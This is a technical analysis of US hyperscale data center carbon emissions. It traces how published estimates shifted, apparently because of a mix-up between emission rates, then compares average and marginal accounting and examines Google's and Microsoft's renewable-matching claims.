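| February 2026 draft | 403 hyperscale | 93.7 TWh | More than 52 | About 561 | 52% above |
| June 2026 preprint | 403 hyperscale | 81.8 TWh | 44.6 | 545 | 48% above |
| Published estimate | 403 hyperscale | 82 TWh | 25.7 | About 314 | About 15% below |

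The last row uses the unrounded 81.8 TWh for the intensity and the June preprint's US average of 370 grams for the comparison. (The 2024 preprint counts other greenhouse gases as well as CO2, but for power plants the difference is tiny.)

Estimated emissions fell by 8 million tons from February to June, mostly because of a lower load coefficient, 0.58 instead of the 0.663 that Guidi and colleagues used in the February draft. That change cut the electricity estimate by an eighth and accounts for nearly 7 million tons of the drop. Newer power plant data account for the rest.

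The 42% drop in emissions from June to November is harder to explain, because neither electricity use nor the fuel shares changed. Emissions fell by about the same proportion in the lowest scenario (from 36.9 to 21 million tons) and the highest (from 53.8 to 31 million), so the team must have changed the carbon intensity, not the load scenarios.

### Which total fits the fuel mix

Anyone can check the two totals by multiplying each fuel's share of the electricity by that fuel's CO2 emission rate. EPA's summary tables don't list rates by fuel, but they do include places that rely almost entirely on one fuel.

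Plants in and around New York City generated 98% of their electricity from gas in 2023 and emitted 392 grams per kilowatt-hour. West Virginia's plants, which used 86% coal and 7% gas, emitted 887 grams. Subtracting the gas plants' contribution and dividing by the coal share gives about 1,000 grams for coal. A rough estimate for oil is about 800 grams, based on the mostly oil-fired plants on Oahu, Hawaii.

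| Source | Share of the data centers' electricity | Emission rate (g/kWh) | Contribution (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 15.2% | 1,000 | 152 |
| Natural gas | 38.2% | 392 | 150 |
| Oil and other fossil fuels | 0.5% | 800 | 4 |
| Nuclear and renewables | 46.2% | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **306** |

At 306 grams per kilowatt-hour, 81.8 TWh would produce 25.0 million tons, within 3% of the published total. This method probably underestimates emissions slightly, because the same rates give 338 grams for the national fuel mix, while EPA's actual average is 348. Correcting for that difference raises the data centers' carbon intensity to about 315 grams and their total emissions to 25.8 million tons.

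The June figure of 545 grams doesn't fit. If all the fossil power had come from coal plants as dirty as West Virginia's, the intensity would have been about 539 grams. Some coal plants are dirtier than that, so 545 isn't strictly impossible, but nearly all the fossil power would have had to come from coal. In the preprint's fuel mix, gas made up 71% of the fossil power.

Guidi and colleagues could have caught this error from the figures in their preprint. They reported a carbon intensity 48% above the national average, even though the data centers' fossil share was 54%, below the national 60%, and their coal share was also slightly below the national one. They attributed the high intensity to data centers clustering on dirty grids, but dirty grids would have raised the fossil share too.

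### The likely cause

The eGRID database has two easily confused emission rates. According to EPA's *eGRID2023 Technical Guide* (2025), the total output rate divides emissions by all the electricity generated. The combustion rate divides the same emissions by only the electricity from plants that burn fuel, excluding nuclear, hydro, wind, solar and geothermal power.

Suppose a balancing authority gets 6 TWh a year from gas, 3 TWh from nuclear and 1 TWh from wind, and its gas plants emit 2.4 million tons of CO2. The total output rate is 2.4 million tons over 10 TWh, or 240 grams per kilowatt-hour. The combustion rate is 2.4 million tons over 6 TWh, or 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. A data center that uses 0.2 TWh of the average mix is responsible for 48,000 tons, but multiplying its use by the combustion rate gives 80,000 tons, as if all its electricity came from the gas plants.

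The June preprint seems to make this mistake. In the methods section, Guidi and colleagues label their regional figures "combustion CI" (CI for carbon intensity), with 536 grams for PJM and 643 for MISO. Elsewhere they present the PJM figure as the average intensity of the electricity that data centers in PJM use, and compare it with the US average for all generation.

PJM's fuel mix shows the difference. At the emission rates above, its average intensity should be about 322 grams. Fossil plants generated 60% of its electricity, and 60% of 536 grams is also about 322.

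EPA's rates allow the same test elsewhere. The fourth column below divides EPA's average rate by the share of electricity that came from burning fuel. The result should match the preprint's figure if the team used combustion rates.

| Region | EPA's average (g/kWh) | Share from burning fuel | Average ÷ share (g/kWh) | June preprint (g/kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 333 | 62.9% | 529 | 535 |
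| Oregon | 165 | 39.4% | 419 | 440 |
| Wyoming | 826 | 77.2% | 1,070 | 1,035 |

The Texas row is the best test because EPA's region for the main Texas grid matches the balancing authority, and the two figures differ by 1%. In the other two rows, EPA's figures cover plants within the state, while the team's cover balancing authorities that cross state lines, but the figures still agree to within about 5%.

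The national figures agree a little less well. Multiplying the preprint's 545 grams by the data centers' 54% fossil share gives 294 grams, 6% below the published 314. Some gap is expected because places that burn a lot of coal also tend to get a larger share of their electricity from fossil fuels, and multiplying two averages misses that correlation.

The preprint's formula correctly divides emissions by all the electricity assigned to a data center, including nuclear and renewable power, so the error must have occurred when the team applied it. Picking the wrong column for individual plants wouldn't have been enough to cause it, because a plant that only burns gas has the same rate in both columns. The team may have used the combustion rate for a whole balancing authority, or dropped nuclear plants and wind farms from the average because they have no combustion rate, and either mistake would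 give roughly the same wrong result.

This is an inference from the numbers. Dominici gives the new total without discussing the old one, and only the team's code or a statement from the team could settle the cause. But the other explanations are weak. If the team had started crediting operators with the clean power they buy, the fossil share should have fallen. One more year of power plant data couldn't have cut the intensity by 42% while leaving the fuel shares unchanged.

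### From 90% of demand to a quarter

The same error would explain why the June preprint placed 90% of the data centers' electricity use on grids dirtier than the US average. A typical gas plant emits about 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, above the 370-gram average for all generation. A balancing authority that has one gas plant and gets nearly all its other power from dams therefore counts as dirtier than average when judged by combustion rates. Only balancing authorities that burn almost no fuel, or have very efficient gas plants, would fall below the average.

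Comparing combustion rates on both sides would have given the opposite result. Fuel-burning plants generated 61.4% of US electricity in 2023, so EPA's average of 348 grams becomes 567 grams for those plants alone. The preprint's figure of 545 grams is 4% lower. The team had evidence that data centers were on slightly cleaner grids than average, but reported the reverse because it compared two different kinds of rate.

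Dominici writes that the quarter of demand still on dirtier-than-average grids is often in regions where coal plants generate much of the power. Most of the change in that share is due to PJM, which moves from well above the average carbon intensity to below it. The main Texas grid also moves below the average, and the two balancing authorities that serve most of Oregon's data centers very likely do too.

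PJM accounts for about 40% of the data centers' electricity use. The preprint's regional table lists 37.5 TWh for PJM, which would be 46% of the 82 TWh total, but that table seems to use the old load coefficient of 0.663. It lists 5.3 TWh for the main Texas grid, more than the 4.6 TWh that the preprint's state table lists for all of Texas. Rescaling the regional figures to a coefficient of 0.58 lowers PJM to 32.8 TWh and the main Texas grid to 4.6 TWh, which matches the state table.

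On the same basis, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool together account for about 17% of the electricity use. Both are probably still dirtier than average, and Wyoming adds another 1.5%. Smaller coal-heavy regions would have to account for the remaining 6% or so of the quarter, which is plausible.

### How much cleaner than average?

Based on the published totals, the data centers' carbon intensity is 15% below the preprint's US average of 370 grams, which comes from the website Our World in Data. It is about 10% below EPA's average of 348 grams, which is a fairer comparison because the study's plant data also come from EPA.

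Even the 10% figure depends on where the team drew the grid boundaries. The ten states with the highest emissions in the preprint account for 80% of the electricity. If each of these states is assigned the average emission rate of its main EPA subregion instead of its balancing authority, the intensity is about 337 grams per kilowatt-hour, only 3% below the national average. At that rate, the 403 data centers would emit 27.5 million tons.

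Hyperscale data centers therefore seem to use electricity about as carbon-intensive as everyone else's, or slightly less so. Their emissions are large mainly because they use so much electricity. Based on the February draft's figure for national emissions, 25.7 million tons would be a little over 0.5% of the US total, compared with the 1.1% the draft reported.

### The 2024 preprint's "48% above average"

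*Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* first claimed that data centers' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive than the US average, and the claim has been repeated widely since. That preprint covers data centers of all sizes, so the published hyperscale study doesn't directly replace it. But the preprint used almost the same method, and its numbers have the same problem.

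The clearest example is California, where the 2024 preprint gives the main balancing authority a carbon intensity of 373 grams per kilowatt-hour, just above the national average. Gas plants emit about 390 grams per kilowatt-hour, so an average of 373 would mean that nearly all the electricity came from gas. But California's plants generated more than half of their electricity without combustion in 2023.

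The preprint's fuel mix allows a rough correction of the emissions total. Fossil fuels supply 56% of the electricity and coal alone supplies 16%, which leaves about 40% for gas. At the emission rates above, that mix would emit roughly 320 grams per kilowatt-hour, about 14% below the national average of 369 used in the preprint. Emissions for 192.6 TWh would then be around 60 million tons instead of 105.6 million.

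Several other statements in the preprint depend on the wrong intensity:

- Its authors put data centers at 2.18% of US carbon emissions from energy. With the correction, the share is nearer 1.3%.
- They reported a threefold rise from an estimate of 31.5 million tons for all data centers in 2018. The corrected rise is about twofold.
- They described the data centers' electricity as similar in intensity to China's (582 grams) and Australia's (549). By the same country figures, Italy's 331 is much closer.

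They also reported that about 95% of data centers were in areas where electricity was more carbon-intensive than the national average, and suggested that companies often overlook this when choosing where to build. The suggestion could still be true, but the 95% figure no longer supports it.

This error doesn't affect the 2024 preprint's estimate of a 4.6% share of national electricity, because that estimate doesn't depend on the emission rates. A separate weakness of the estimate is its assumed load of 75% for every building.

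### Wyoming and Oregon

Dominici said electricity in Wyoming produces more than twice as much carbon per unit as electricity in Oregon, which is close to the ratio of 2.4 between the June preprint's figures of 1,035 and 440 grams. But those figures are combustion rates, so they mainly compare Wyoming's coal plants with Oregon's gas plants and leave out most of the difference made by Oregon's dams.

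The gap in carbon intensity between power plants in Wyoming and those in Oregon is much wider when all generation is included. Wyoming generated 71% of its electricity from coal in 2023 and Oregon generated 43% from hydropower, so EPA's average for Wyoming is 826 grams per kWh, five times Oregon's 165. A data center that uses 0.2 TWh a year would account for about 165,000 tons of CO2 at Wyoming's rate and 33,000 at Oregon's.

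State averages exaggerate the contrast because both states trade a lot of power with their neighbors. EPA's subregion for Colorado and eastern Wyoming averages 470 grams and its Northwest subregion averages 287, a ratio of 1.6. "More than twice" falls between the state and subregion ratios and is a reasonable description, though it could also be left over from the June figures.

The published study's estimate of Oregon's emissions must be much lower than the preprint's, which was 4.9 million tons, the second highest of any state. Focal News' *Harvard-led study finds largest U.S. data centers emit as much carbon* (2026) reports that Virginia, Iowa and Ohio account for about half, presumably of emissions rather than electricity use, because Oregon uses more electricity than either Iowa or Ohio.

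The arithmetic supports that reading. At 322 grams per kilowatt-hour, Virginia's data centers would emit 6.8 million tons and Ohio's 2.9 million. Iowa's would also emit about 2.9 million at 417 grams, the average for EPA's upper Midwest subregion. Together, the three states would emit 12.6 million tons, or 49% of the published total. If Oregon now ranks below all three, the 11 TWh its data centers use must average less than about 265 grams.

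Dominici concludes that a data center's location affects its climate impact nearly as much as the work it does. Between Oregon and Wyoming, location may matter more than the work. The highest load the team considered is 46% above the lowest, while the carbon intensity of Wyoming's electricity is more than twice that of Oregon's. Wyoming has little effect on the national total, though, because it has two of the 403 facilities. Most of the electricity use is in regions with much more similar carbon intensities.

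### What the CO2 total leaves out

The study covers only the CO2 from power plants that generate the data centers' electricity. EPA's rates exclude the emissions from extracting, processing and transporting fuel, and from building the plants.

For gas, the main omission is methane, which leaks from wells, pipelines and processing equipment. Gas plants supplied about 31 TWh of the data centers' electricity, and generating that much takes about 4.5 million tons of methane. EPA counts a ton of methane as 28 tons of CO2 over a century. If an amount equal to 1% of the gas burned leaked, it would add about 1.2 million tons of CO2-equivalent, or 5% of the published total. A 3% leak would add nearly 15%. Methane has a much stronger effect over the first 20 years, so the omission would be larger if measured over that period.

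Power plants also emit methane and nitrous oxide from their chimneys. These gases add about 0.5% to EPA's national rate. EPA counts the CO2 from burning wood and other biomass as zero, assuming the biomass absorbed the same amount while growing. Biomass supplies about 1% of US electricity, so this choice has a limited effect on the total.

The estimate also omits the diesel generators that data centers keep for power cuts and run regularly for testing. If all 403 facilities ran entirely on diesel for 20 hours a year, at the roughly 800 grams per kilowatt-hour of Oahu's oil plants, they would emit about 150,000 tons of CO2, or 0.6% of the total. The exhaust may matter much more to people living nearby.

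Building and equipping data centers also causes emissions. Producing cement and steel releases a lot of CO2, and chip factories use large amounts of electricity, often in other countries. Operators replace servers every few years, so the emissions from making hardware recur throughout a building's life. On a very clean grid, construction and hardware could make up most of an operator's footprint, while in Wyoming electricity would probably still account for most of it.

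## Average emissions and the emissions that added demand causes

The published 25.7 million metric tons is the 403 data centers' share of the CO2 from their grids. It doesn't measure how much lower emissions would be without the data centers. That depends on which power plants would run less or would never have opened.

The study uses average (or attributional) accounting, which divides up existing emissions. Marginal (or consequential) accounting estimates how much an added load changes emissions. In the June preprint, Guidi and colleagues write that anyone deciding when or where to operate a new data center should use consequential methods, but they leave that work for the future.

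### A 100 MW data center on a small grid

Suppose a grid supplies a steady 900 MW, of which 400 MW is nuclear, 350 MW gas and 150 MW coal. The gas plants emit 0.4 tons of CO2 per megawatt-hour and the coal plant emits 1 ton, so the grid emits 290 tons an hour. A new data center then draws a constant 100 MW, or 876,000 MWh a year.

The nuclear and coal plants are already at full output, so the gas plants raise their output from 350 to 450 MW. The grid now emits 330 tons an hour while generating 1,000 MW, an average of 330 grams per kilowatt-hour. The data center uses a tenth of the electricity, so average accounting assigns it a tenth of the emissions, or 289,000 tons a year.

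The short-run marginal rate measures how emissions change when existing plants adjust their output to meet added demand. In this example, adding 100 MW of demand raised emissions by 40 tons an hour, or 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Over a year, that adds up to 350,000 tons. If a coal plant with spare capacity had supplied the extra power a fifth of the time, the rate would have been 520 grams per kilowatt-hour.

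The long-run marginal rate also accounts for the plants that companies build, close or keep open because of the load. Suppose developers build new plants to supply all of the data center's electricity, 60% from efficient gas plants (350 grams) and 40% from wind and solar. The rate is then 210 grams, well below the grid average.

Or suppose the coal plant's owner had planned to close it and let gas replace it, but keeps it open because of the data center. Without the data center, the grid would have run on 400 MW of nuclear and 500 MW of gas, and emitted 200 tons an hour. With the data center, the grid emits 330 tons an hour. The difference of 130 tons an hour is 1,300 grams for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses. That is more than coal's own rate because the coal plant generates 50 MW more than the data center uses, and this extra power replaces gas power that other customers would have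 used.

| Measure | What happens | Grams per kWh | Tons of CO2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | The data center gets a share of every plant | 330 | 289,000 |
| Short-run marginal | Gas plants turn up | 400 | 350,000 |
| Short-run marginal | Gas turns up 80% of the time, coal 20% | 520 | 456,000 |
| Long-run marginal | Developers build gas, wind and solar | 210 | 184,000 |
| Long-run marginal | A 150 MW coal plant stays open | 1,300 | 1,139,000 |

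The figures of 289,000, 350,000 and 1,139,000 tons all describe a grid with the same plants running at the same output. The two marginal figures differ only in what they assume would have happened without the data center, and the average figure doesn't depend on that assumption.

### The case for average accounting

The argument for average accounting is that all customers on a grid draw on the same pool of electricity. If an old factory that used 100 MW closed, gas plants would reduce their output by as much as if the data center closed, so there is no physical reason to assign the nuclear power to the factory and the gas power to the data center. If every kilowatt-hour counts equally, and customers' shares of emissions must add up to what the plants emitted, each customer has to get the average rate.

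One objection is that kilowatt-hours shouldn't always count equally. A regulator deciding whether to connect the data center can treat the factory's electricity use as fixed, because the factory will be there whether or not the data center is connected.

Average accounting also leaves out part of the data center's effect. In the example, the data center raises emissions by 40 tons an hour but is assigned only 33. The other 7 tons an hour, about 61,000 tons a year, are assigned to the other customers, whose average rises from 322 to 330 grams even though their electricity use has not changed.

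Average emissions can also fall while the emissions caused by added demand stay the same. *One number per hour is not enough* (2026), a study of data centers in PJM, describes how this could happen during a coal phase-out if the remaining coal plants still respond to added demand where data centers connect to the grid.

### The case for marginal accounting

Marginal accounting assumes that people should judge a decision by what it changes. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used standard for corporate emissions accounts, takes this view of projects that change electricity use, according to *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time* (2026). This assumption is hard to dispute. The method also assumes that researchers can tell which power plants respond to a change in demand, which is much less certain.

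Nobody can observe the same grid with and without a data center, so researchers have to model at least one of the two cases. Operators may also adjust many plants at once instead of a single marginal one. The reading list in Electricity Maps' *About marginal emissions* includes an article with "Does the marginal power plant really exist?" in its title.

Marginal rates can still be useful approximations. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) added a 200 MW load to a simulated grid at 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of place and hour. Total emissions rose 14% more than the marginal rates had predicted. The study did not test the rates against a real grid.

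A single emission rate becomes less reliable as the added load grows, because a large increase can exceed one plant's spare capacity, and another plant with a different emission rate must then supply the rest. According to *One number per hour is not enough*, this problem should shrink as coal plants close and the remaining plants become more alike.

Marginal emissions also can't be summed across customers. In the example, applying the marginal rate of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour to all 1,000 MW gives 400 tons an hour, but the plants emit only 330. The rate is right for any one customer leaving but wrong for all of them leaving together, because then the nuclear plant would shut down too. For the same reason, the effect of removing all 403 data centers isn't 403 times the effect of removing one.

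Average accounting is better for comparing the data centers' emissions with Denmark's, because both totals are sums of emissions that actually occurred, but it is the wrong method for deciding whether to build another data center.

The long-run rate is the relevant one for that decision. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US energy research center, publishes estimates of both kinds of marginal rate. NLR's *Long-Run Marginal Emission Rates for Electricity* recommends long-run rates for changes in demand that last more than several years, such as a data center's. Short-run rates suit smaller decisions, such as moving a computing job from the afternoon to the night. The long-run rate is harder to estimate because it depends on future fuel prices, policies and construction times.

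### What models of the US grid find

Several recent studies model the same grid with different amounts of data center demand and compare the results. For *Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026), the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for clean energy, used a federal planning model that finds the cheapest mix of power plants. It ran the model once with medium growth in data center demand and once with none.

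Clemmer and colleagues projected that, under current policies, data center growth would raise power plant emissions in 2035 by 229 million tons, or 19%. Gas and coal would supply more than 60% of the added electricity, and wind and solar nearly 40%. If the federal tax credits for clean power were restored, wind and solar would supply 60 to 70% of the added electricity between 2035 and 2050. The long-run marginal emissions rate therefore depends heavily on whether Congress restores the credits.

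The model leaves out the shortage of gas turbines, which would reduce the role of gas, and some recent federal actions against wind and solar, which would increase it.

*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026) compares projections for medium and high growth in data center demand. Data centers use 10% of US generation in 2030 in the medium case and 14% in the high case. Developers can't add much new capacity by then, so existing gas and coal plants supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity. By 2035 developers have time to build, and what they build depends on prices. Solar additions more than double if clean technology is cheap and fossil fuels are expensive, and gas dominates if the reverse is true.

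In these results, high growth adds about 110 to 131 million tons of emissions in 2030 and 61 to 148 million tons in 2035. If the country would otherwise generate about 4,700 TWh in 2030 and 5,100 TWh in 2035, the extra demand is roughly 220 TWh and 370 TWh. Dividing the added emissions by the extra demand gives a marginal rate of about 500 to 600 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2030 and 160 to 400 grams in 2035. These rates rely on rounded percentages, so they could easily be off by a quarter, but the fall between the two years is large.

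A model from EPRI researchers gives a less favorable long-run result. In *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026) modeled adding 10 to 150 GW of constant load to the US grid. They ran each case twice, once with power plants frozen at 2024 levels and once with new construction allowed. The added electricity was more carbon-intensive than the existing grid's both times, but the gap was up to 24% smaller with new construction.

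Johnson and colleagues also modeled 49 GW of new data centers at the locations developers have announced, while holding the set of power plants fixed. About 13 GW went to the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. The region's emissions rose by roughly 70 million tons a year, or about 600 grams per kilowatt-hour of added demand, excluding any emissions from imported electricity. PJM's average rate is about 322 grams. Holding the plants fixed makes this an extreme case, but it shows that an average rate can greatly understate the emissions caused by rapid growth in one place.

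Construction times also affect the long-run generation mix. *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads* (2026) models a synthetic grid that resembles the main Texas grid. In the model, existing fossil plants run as much as they can at first, and then new gas plants take over the steady load. Raising the construction time for gas plants from three to four years shifted the cheapest mix toward wind.

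### Coal plants that stay open

Some utilities have linked later coal closures to demand growth. Walton (2026), in *APS expects sales to double by 2041*, reports that Arizona Public Service plans to keep using coal until 2038. The utility expects peak demand to grow by about 3.4% a year, driven by industry and data centers. Clemmer and colleagues write that many utilities cite data centers as a reason to delay coal closures or build gas plants. Utilities can have other reasons too, so these statements don't prove that the plants would have closed without data centers.

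The Campbell plant in Michigan is a poor example of the effect of data centers, because the federal government ordered it to stay open. The Energy Department issued its seventh such order in November 2026, after a court had thrown out an earlier one (Walton 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order*). The owner says it has spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

A delayed closure raises emissions only if the plant runs. The department ordered six power plants to delay their retirements in 2025. Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*, found that two of them produced no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. If the coal plant in the 100 MW example stayed open but sat idle, the 1,300-gram rate would not apply.

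Nationally, coal generation rose 13% in 2025, but EIA attributes the rise to cold weather and relatively high gas prices. Utility Dive (2026) reports an EIA forecast that coal generation will fall 8% in 2026 and 6% in 2027. Coal generation could still fall faster without data centers.

### New gas and new clean power

*Solar Power Generation Drives Electricity Generation Growth Over The Next Two Years* (Hodge, 2026) reports EIA's January forecast that gas generation will grow by 23% on the main Texas grid and 5% in PJM between 2025 and 2027, partly because of data centers. The following month, EIA simulated higher demand across the country. In that simulation, gas generation grew by 123 TWh over the same two years, compared with 29 TWh in EIA's main forecast.

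However, most of the new capacity is clean. Between January and November 2025, the United States added 25.4 GW of solar, about 5.5 GW of wind and around 4 GW of gas, according to federal figures in Utility Dive. *As coal burn declines, rising power demand* (Walton, 2026) reports that the EIA expects renewables to meet most of the growth in demand.

The mix of planned power plants may be shifting toward fossil fuels. In *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, Taylor and Reolfi (2026) find that clean power is still the largest part of planned capacity, but its growth has slowed while fossil plans have increased. Adjusted for how much of the time each type of plant typically runs, planned gas capacity is now comparable to planned wind and solar. In 2025, developers canceled 4.7% of planned clean capacity and 2.9% of planned fossil capacity.

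Whether data centers mostly cause new clean generation depends on what developers would have built without the added demand, and that can't be determined from EIA's forecast alone. Suppose demand grows by 100 TWh and new solar farms add 100 TWh, so renewables meet all the growth. If developers built the farms because of the added demand, that demand caused solar generation. If they would have built them anyway, it caused fossil generation, because coal and gas plants would have run less without it.

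In Carter and colleagues' medium case for 2030, new clean plants meet all the growth in demand. But when they model more data centers, existing gas and coal plants supply most of the extra electricity.

### Is 25.7 million tons too high or too low?

The published total of 25.7 million tons is probably below short-run marginal emissions. It implies about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, while a typical gas plant emits about 392. If existing gas plants had supplied all 82 TWh, emissions would have been 32 million tons. If coal had supplied a fifth and gas the rest, they would have been 42 million. For marginal emissions to be as low as 25.7 million tons, gas would have had to supply 80% of the electricity and carbon-free plants the other 20%, with no coal. That could happen where wind and solar farms often have surplus power, but *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence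 Data Centers* (2026) notes that fossil plants frequently meet increases in US demand, mostly with gas and to a lesser extent coal.

The June preprint's estimate of 44.6 million tons is close to the upper figure. Guidi and colleagues appear to have used combustion rates, which would make their estimate a crude measure of short-run marginal emissions, though they didn't present it as one.

The long-run figure could be above or below 25.7 million tons. For 82 TWh, the marginal rates derived from Carter and colleagues' results for 2035 would give 13 to 33 million tons. Clemmer and colleagues' mix under current policies would give about 19 million tons if fossil fuels supplied 60% of the total and were all gas, or 27 million if a quarter of the fossil share was coal. Johnson and colleagues' finding that added supply is dirtier than the existing grid implies more than about 28 million. On balance,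 the long-run figure is more likely to be slightly above 25.7 million than below it.

These models cover future growth, and none of them simulates the grid without the 403 existing data centers. Without those, some coal plants might have closed years ago, and some wind farms might never have opened. The emissions the data centers have caused also depend on whether the companies' clean-power contracts led to new plants.

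The choice of measure matters even more for individual locations. Dominici's comparison of Wyoming and Oregon doesn't show how much a new data center would add to emissions in either state. Opening a data center doesn't give an Oregon dam more water, so a gas plant may have to supply the added electricity. If gas plants supply it in both states, moving a planned data center from Wyoming to Oregon would barely reduce emissions. If coal plants supply it in Wyoming and gas plants in Oregon, the move would cut emissions by about 600 grams per kilowatt-hour.

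## Clean-power purchases and the companies' claims

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each report that they matched 100% of their electricity use with renewable energy in 2025, and Meta makes a similar claim. The Harvard-led study assigns the 403 data centers a power mix that is 54% fossil fuel. Both the claims and the estimate can be right, because the study counts the power plants on a data center's grid, while the companies count electricity they have paid for, which may come from another grid and another time of day.

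One of the two main ways companies pay for clean power is a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long contract, often for 10 to 20 years, to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. The electricity rarely reaches the buyer's buildings. In many PPAs, the developer sells the power on its local market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price in cash. If the agreed price is $45 per megawatt-hour, the company pays the developer $10 when the market price is $35, and the developer pays the company $10 when it is $55.

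An energy certificate is the right to claim the use of one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. A wind or solar farm gets one for each megawatt-hour it generates, and a PPA usually includes them. The owner can also sell certificates separately from the electricity, and these are called unbundled. For example, a wind farm in Kansas could sell its power to the local utility and its certificates to a company in Virginia. The company could then report using wind power, and the utility's customers shouldn't claim the same power.

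To claim 100% clean power, a company compares its total clean-power certificates for the year with its electricity use that year. This method, called yearly matching, does not account for the hours in which the power plants ran.

### One data center, counted three ways

Suppose a data center in PJM draws a constant 20 MW, or 175,200 MWh a year. Its owner has a contract with a solar farm that generates 60 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. The farm generates 480 MWh a day, exactly as much as the data center uses.

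Location-based accounting excludes the contract and applies PJM's average of about 322 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which puts the data center's emissions at 56,400 tons a year. Market-based accounting credits the owner with the solar farm's certificates, so it counts the data center's emissions as zero.

Matching by the hour gives a figure in between. The solar farm covers the data center's full 20 MW for eight hours a day, which is a third of its use. The farm's other 40 MW in those hours goes to other customers, and the grid supplies the data center for the remaining sixteen hours.

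| Method | Electricity the contract covers | CO2 in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | None | 56,400 tons |
| Market-based, matched by the year | 175,200 MWh | 0 |
| Market-based, matched by the hour | 58,400 MWh | 37,600 tons |

Market-based totals add up correctly only if customers stop counting clean power that someone else has claimed. For example, a grid might generate 10 TWh a year and emit 2.4 million tons, an average of 240 grams per kilowatt-hour. A data center there buys certificates for 0.2 TWh of wind power and reports zero emissions. If everyone else still uses the 240-gram average, their reports total 2.352 million tons, leaving 48,000 tons unreported.

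The remedy is a residual mix, the grid average after removing the electricity that buyers have claimed, which is 245 grams in this example. But Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company, notes that comprehensive residual mixes exist only for Europe. Elsewhere, two customers may count the same clean power.

### Google and Microsoft

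Google and Microsoft both publish enough data to compare the two methods. The figures below cover their worldwide operations, including offices. Google's are for calendar 2025, and Microsoft's are for the fiscal year ending in June 2025.

| | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 43.6 TWh | 37.0 TWh |
| Location-based emissions | 15.1 million metric tons | Roughly 12.3 million |
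| Market-based emissions | 2.8 million metric tons | About 2.6 million |
| Share matched with renewables | 100% | 100% |

New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts Google's total electricity use at 43.6 TWh and reports that on-site generation supplied only about 0.05% of it. Nearly all the rest must have come over public grids. Google's data centers used 42 TWh, up 38% in a year, according to S&P Global (2026).

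In the wording that Ernst & Young reviewed, Alphabet claims 100% "electricity procured from renewable sources". Alphabet counts electricity from contracts and on-site generation, and also the renewable electricity already on the grids where it has facilities. The review doesn't show how much each of the three contributes.

The regional figures, in millions of metric tons, show where the purchases are:

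| Region | Location-based | Market-based | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 11.67 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 1.10 | 0.13 | 88% |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.01 | 89% |
| Asia Pacific | 2.25 | 1.88 | 16% |
| World | 15.15 | 2.82 | 81% |

Google's clean-power purchases barely reduce its reported emissions in Asia Pacific, although it claims to match 100% of its electricity use worldwide. Either Google buys more clean power in other regions than it uses there, or renewable power already on Asian grids makes up the difference. Surplus certificates from North America can raise the worldwide percentage but can't lower the emissions reported for Asia, because current rules require certificates to come from the same market as the electricity use.

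The study's estimate could be much lower under a method that counts clean-power contracts. If contracts reduced the 403 data centers' emissions by the same 93% as in the North American row, the estimate would fall from 25.7 million metric tons to about 1.7 million, with no change in how any power plant ran.

Microsoft says in *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026) that it "matched 100%" of its "annual global electricity consumption with renewable energy". Its electricity use rose by more than 24% in the year, and the data centers it owns accounted for about 43% of the total, according to S&P Global (2026). The rest went to leased data centers, offices and other sites.

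Microsoft's reported emissions changed abruptly because the company changed what it counted. Its *2025 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2025) gives location-based emissions of 9,955,368 metric tons for the previous fiscal year and market-based emissions of 259,090. A year later, according to Facilities Dive, emissions from purchased energy had risen from 2% to 13% of the company's total, which was 20.29 million tons. That share is about 2.6 million tons, about ten times the earlier market-based figure.

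Microsoft attributed part of the rise in its total emissions to dropping "non-additional" unbundled certificates, meaning ones that don't lead to new clean power. If its location-based emissions grew in line with its electricity use, they reached about 12.3 million tons, and with the previous year's certificates its market-based emissions would have been about 0.3 million tons instead of 2.6 million. The 2.3 million ton difference corresponds to about 7 TWh at the average carbon intensity of Microsoft's grids, or nearly a fifth of the electricity it used.

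Oddly, Microsoft still reports 100% matching after dropping those certificates, presumably because the standard for matching is looser than the one for the emissions figure. Microsoft may still count the certificates toward matching, or use a surplus in one region to cover a shortage in another.

Microsoft also published electricity use by location for the first time. Changemakr Asia's *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* reports that the data center in Boydton, Virginia, used more than 3 TWh, the most of any Microsoft data center. That is a seventh of the study's estimate for all 142 Virginia facilities on its list. If Boydton ran at the study's central load, its capacity would be about 590 MW. Either Boydton accounts for many of the 142 entries or the study's list omits much of it. S&P Global's chart of the location figures covers only the data centers Microsoft owns, so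 it leaves out more than half of the company's electricity use.

The two companies' figures provide a rough check on the study's 82 TWh estimate. Microsoft used about 21 TWh in North America, 56% of its total. Google's North American emissions imply about 33 TWh in 2025 at the US average carbon intensity, and perhaps 27 TWh in the study period, after allowing for growth. These add up to 47 or 48 TWh, well over half of the study's total, without counting Amazon, Meta or other companies. The figures include Canada, offices and small data centers, so they don't prove the study wrong, but they are another sign that 82 TWh is too low as a national total.

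### Amazon and Meta

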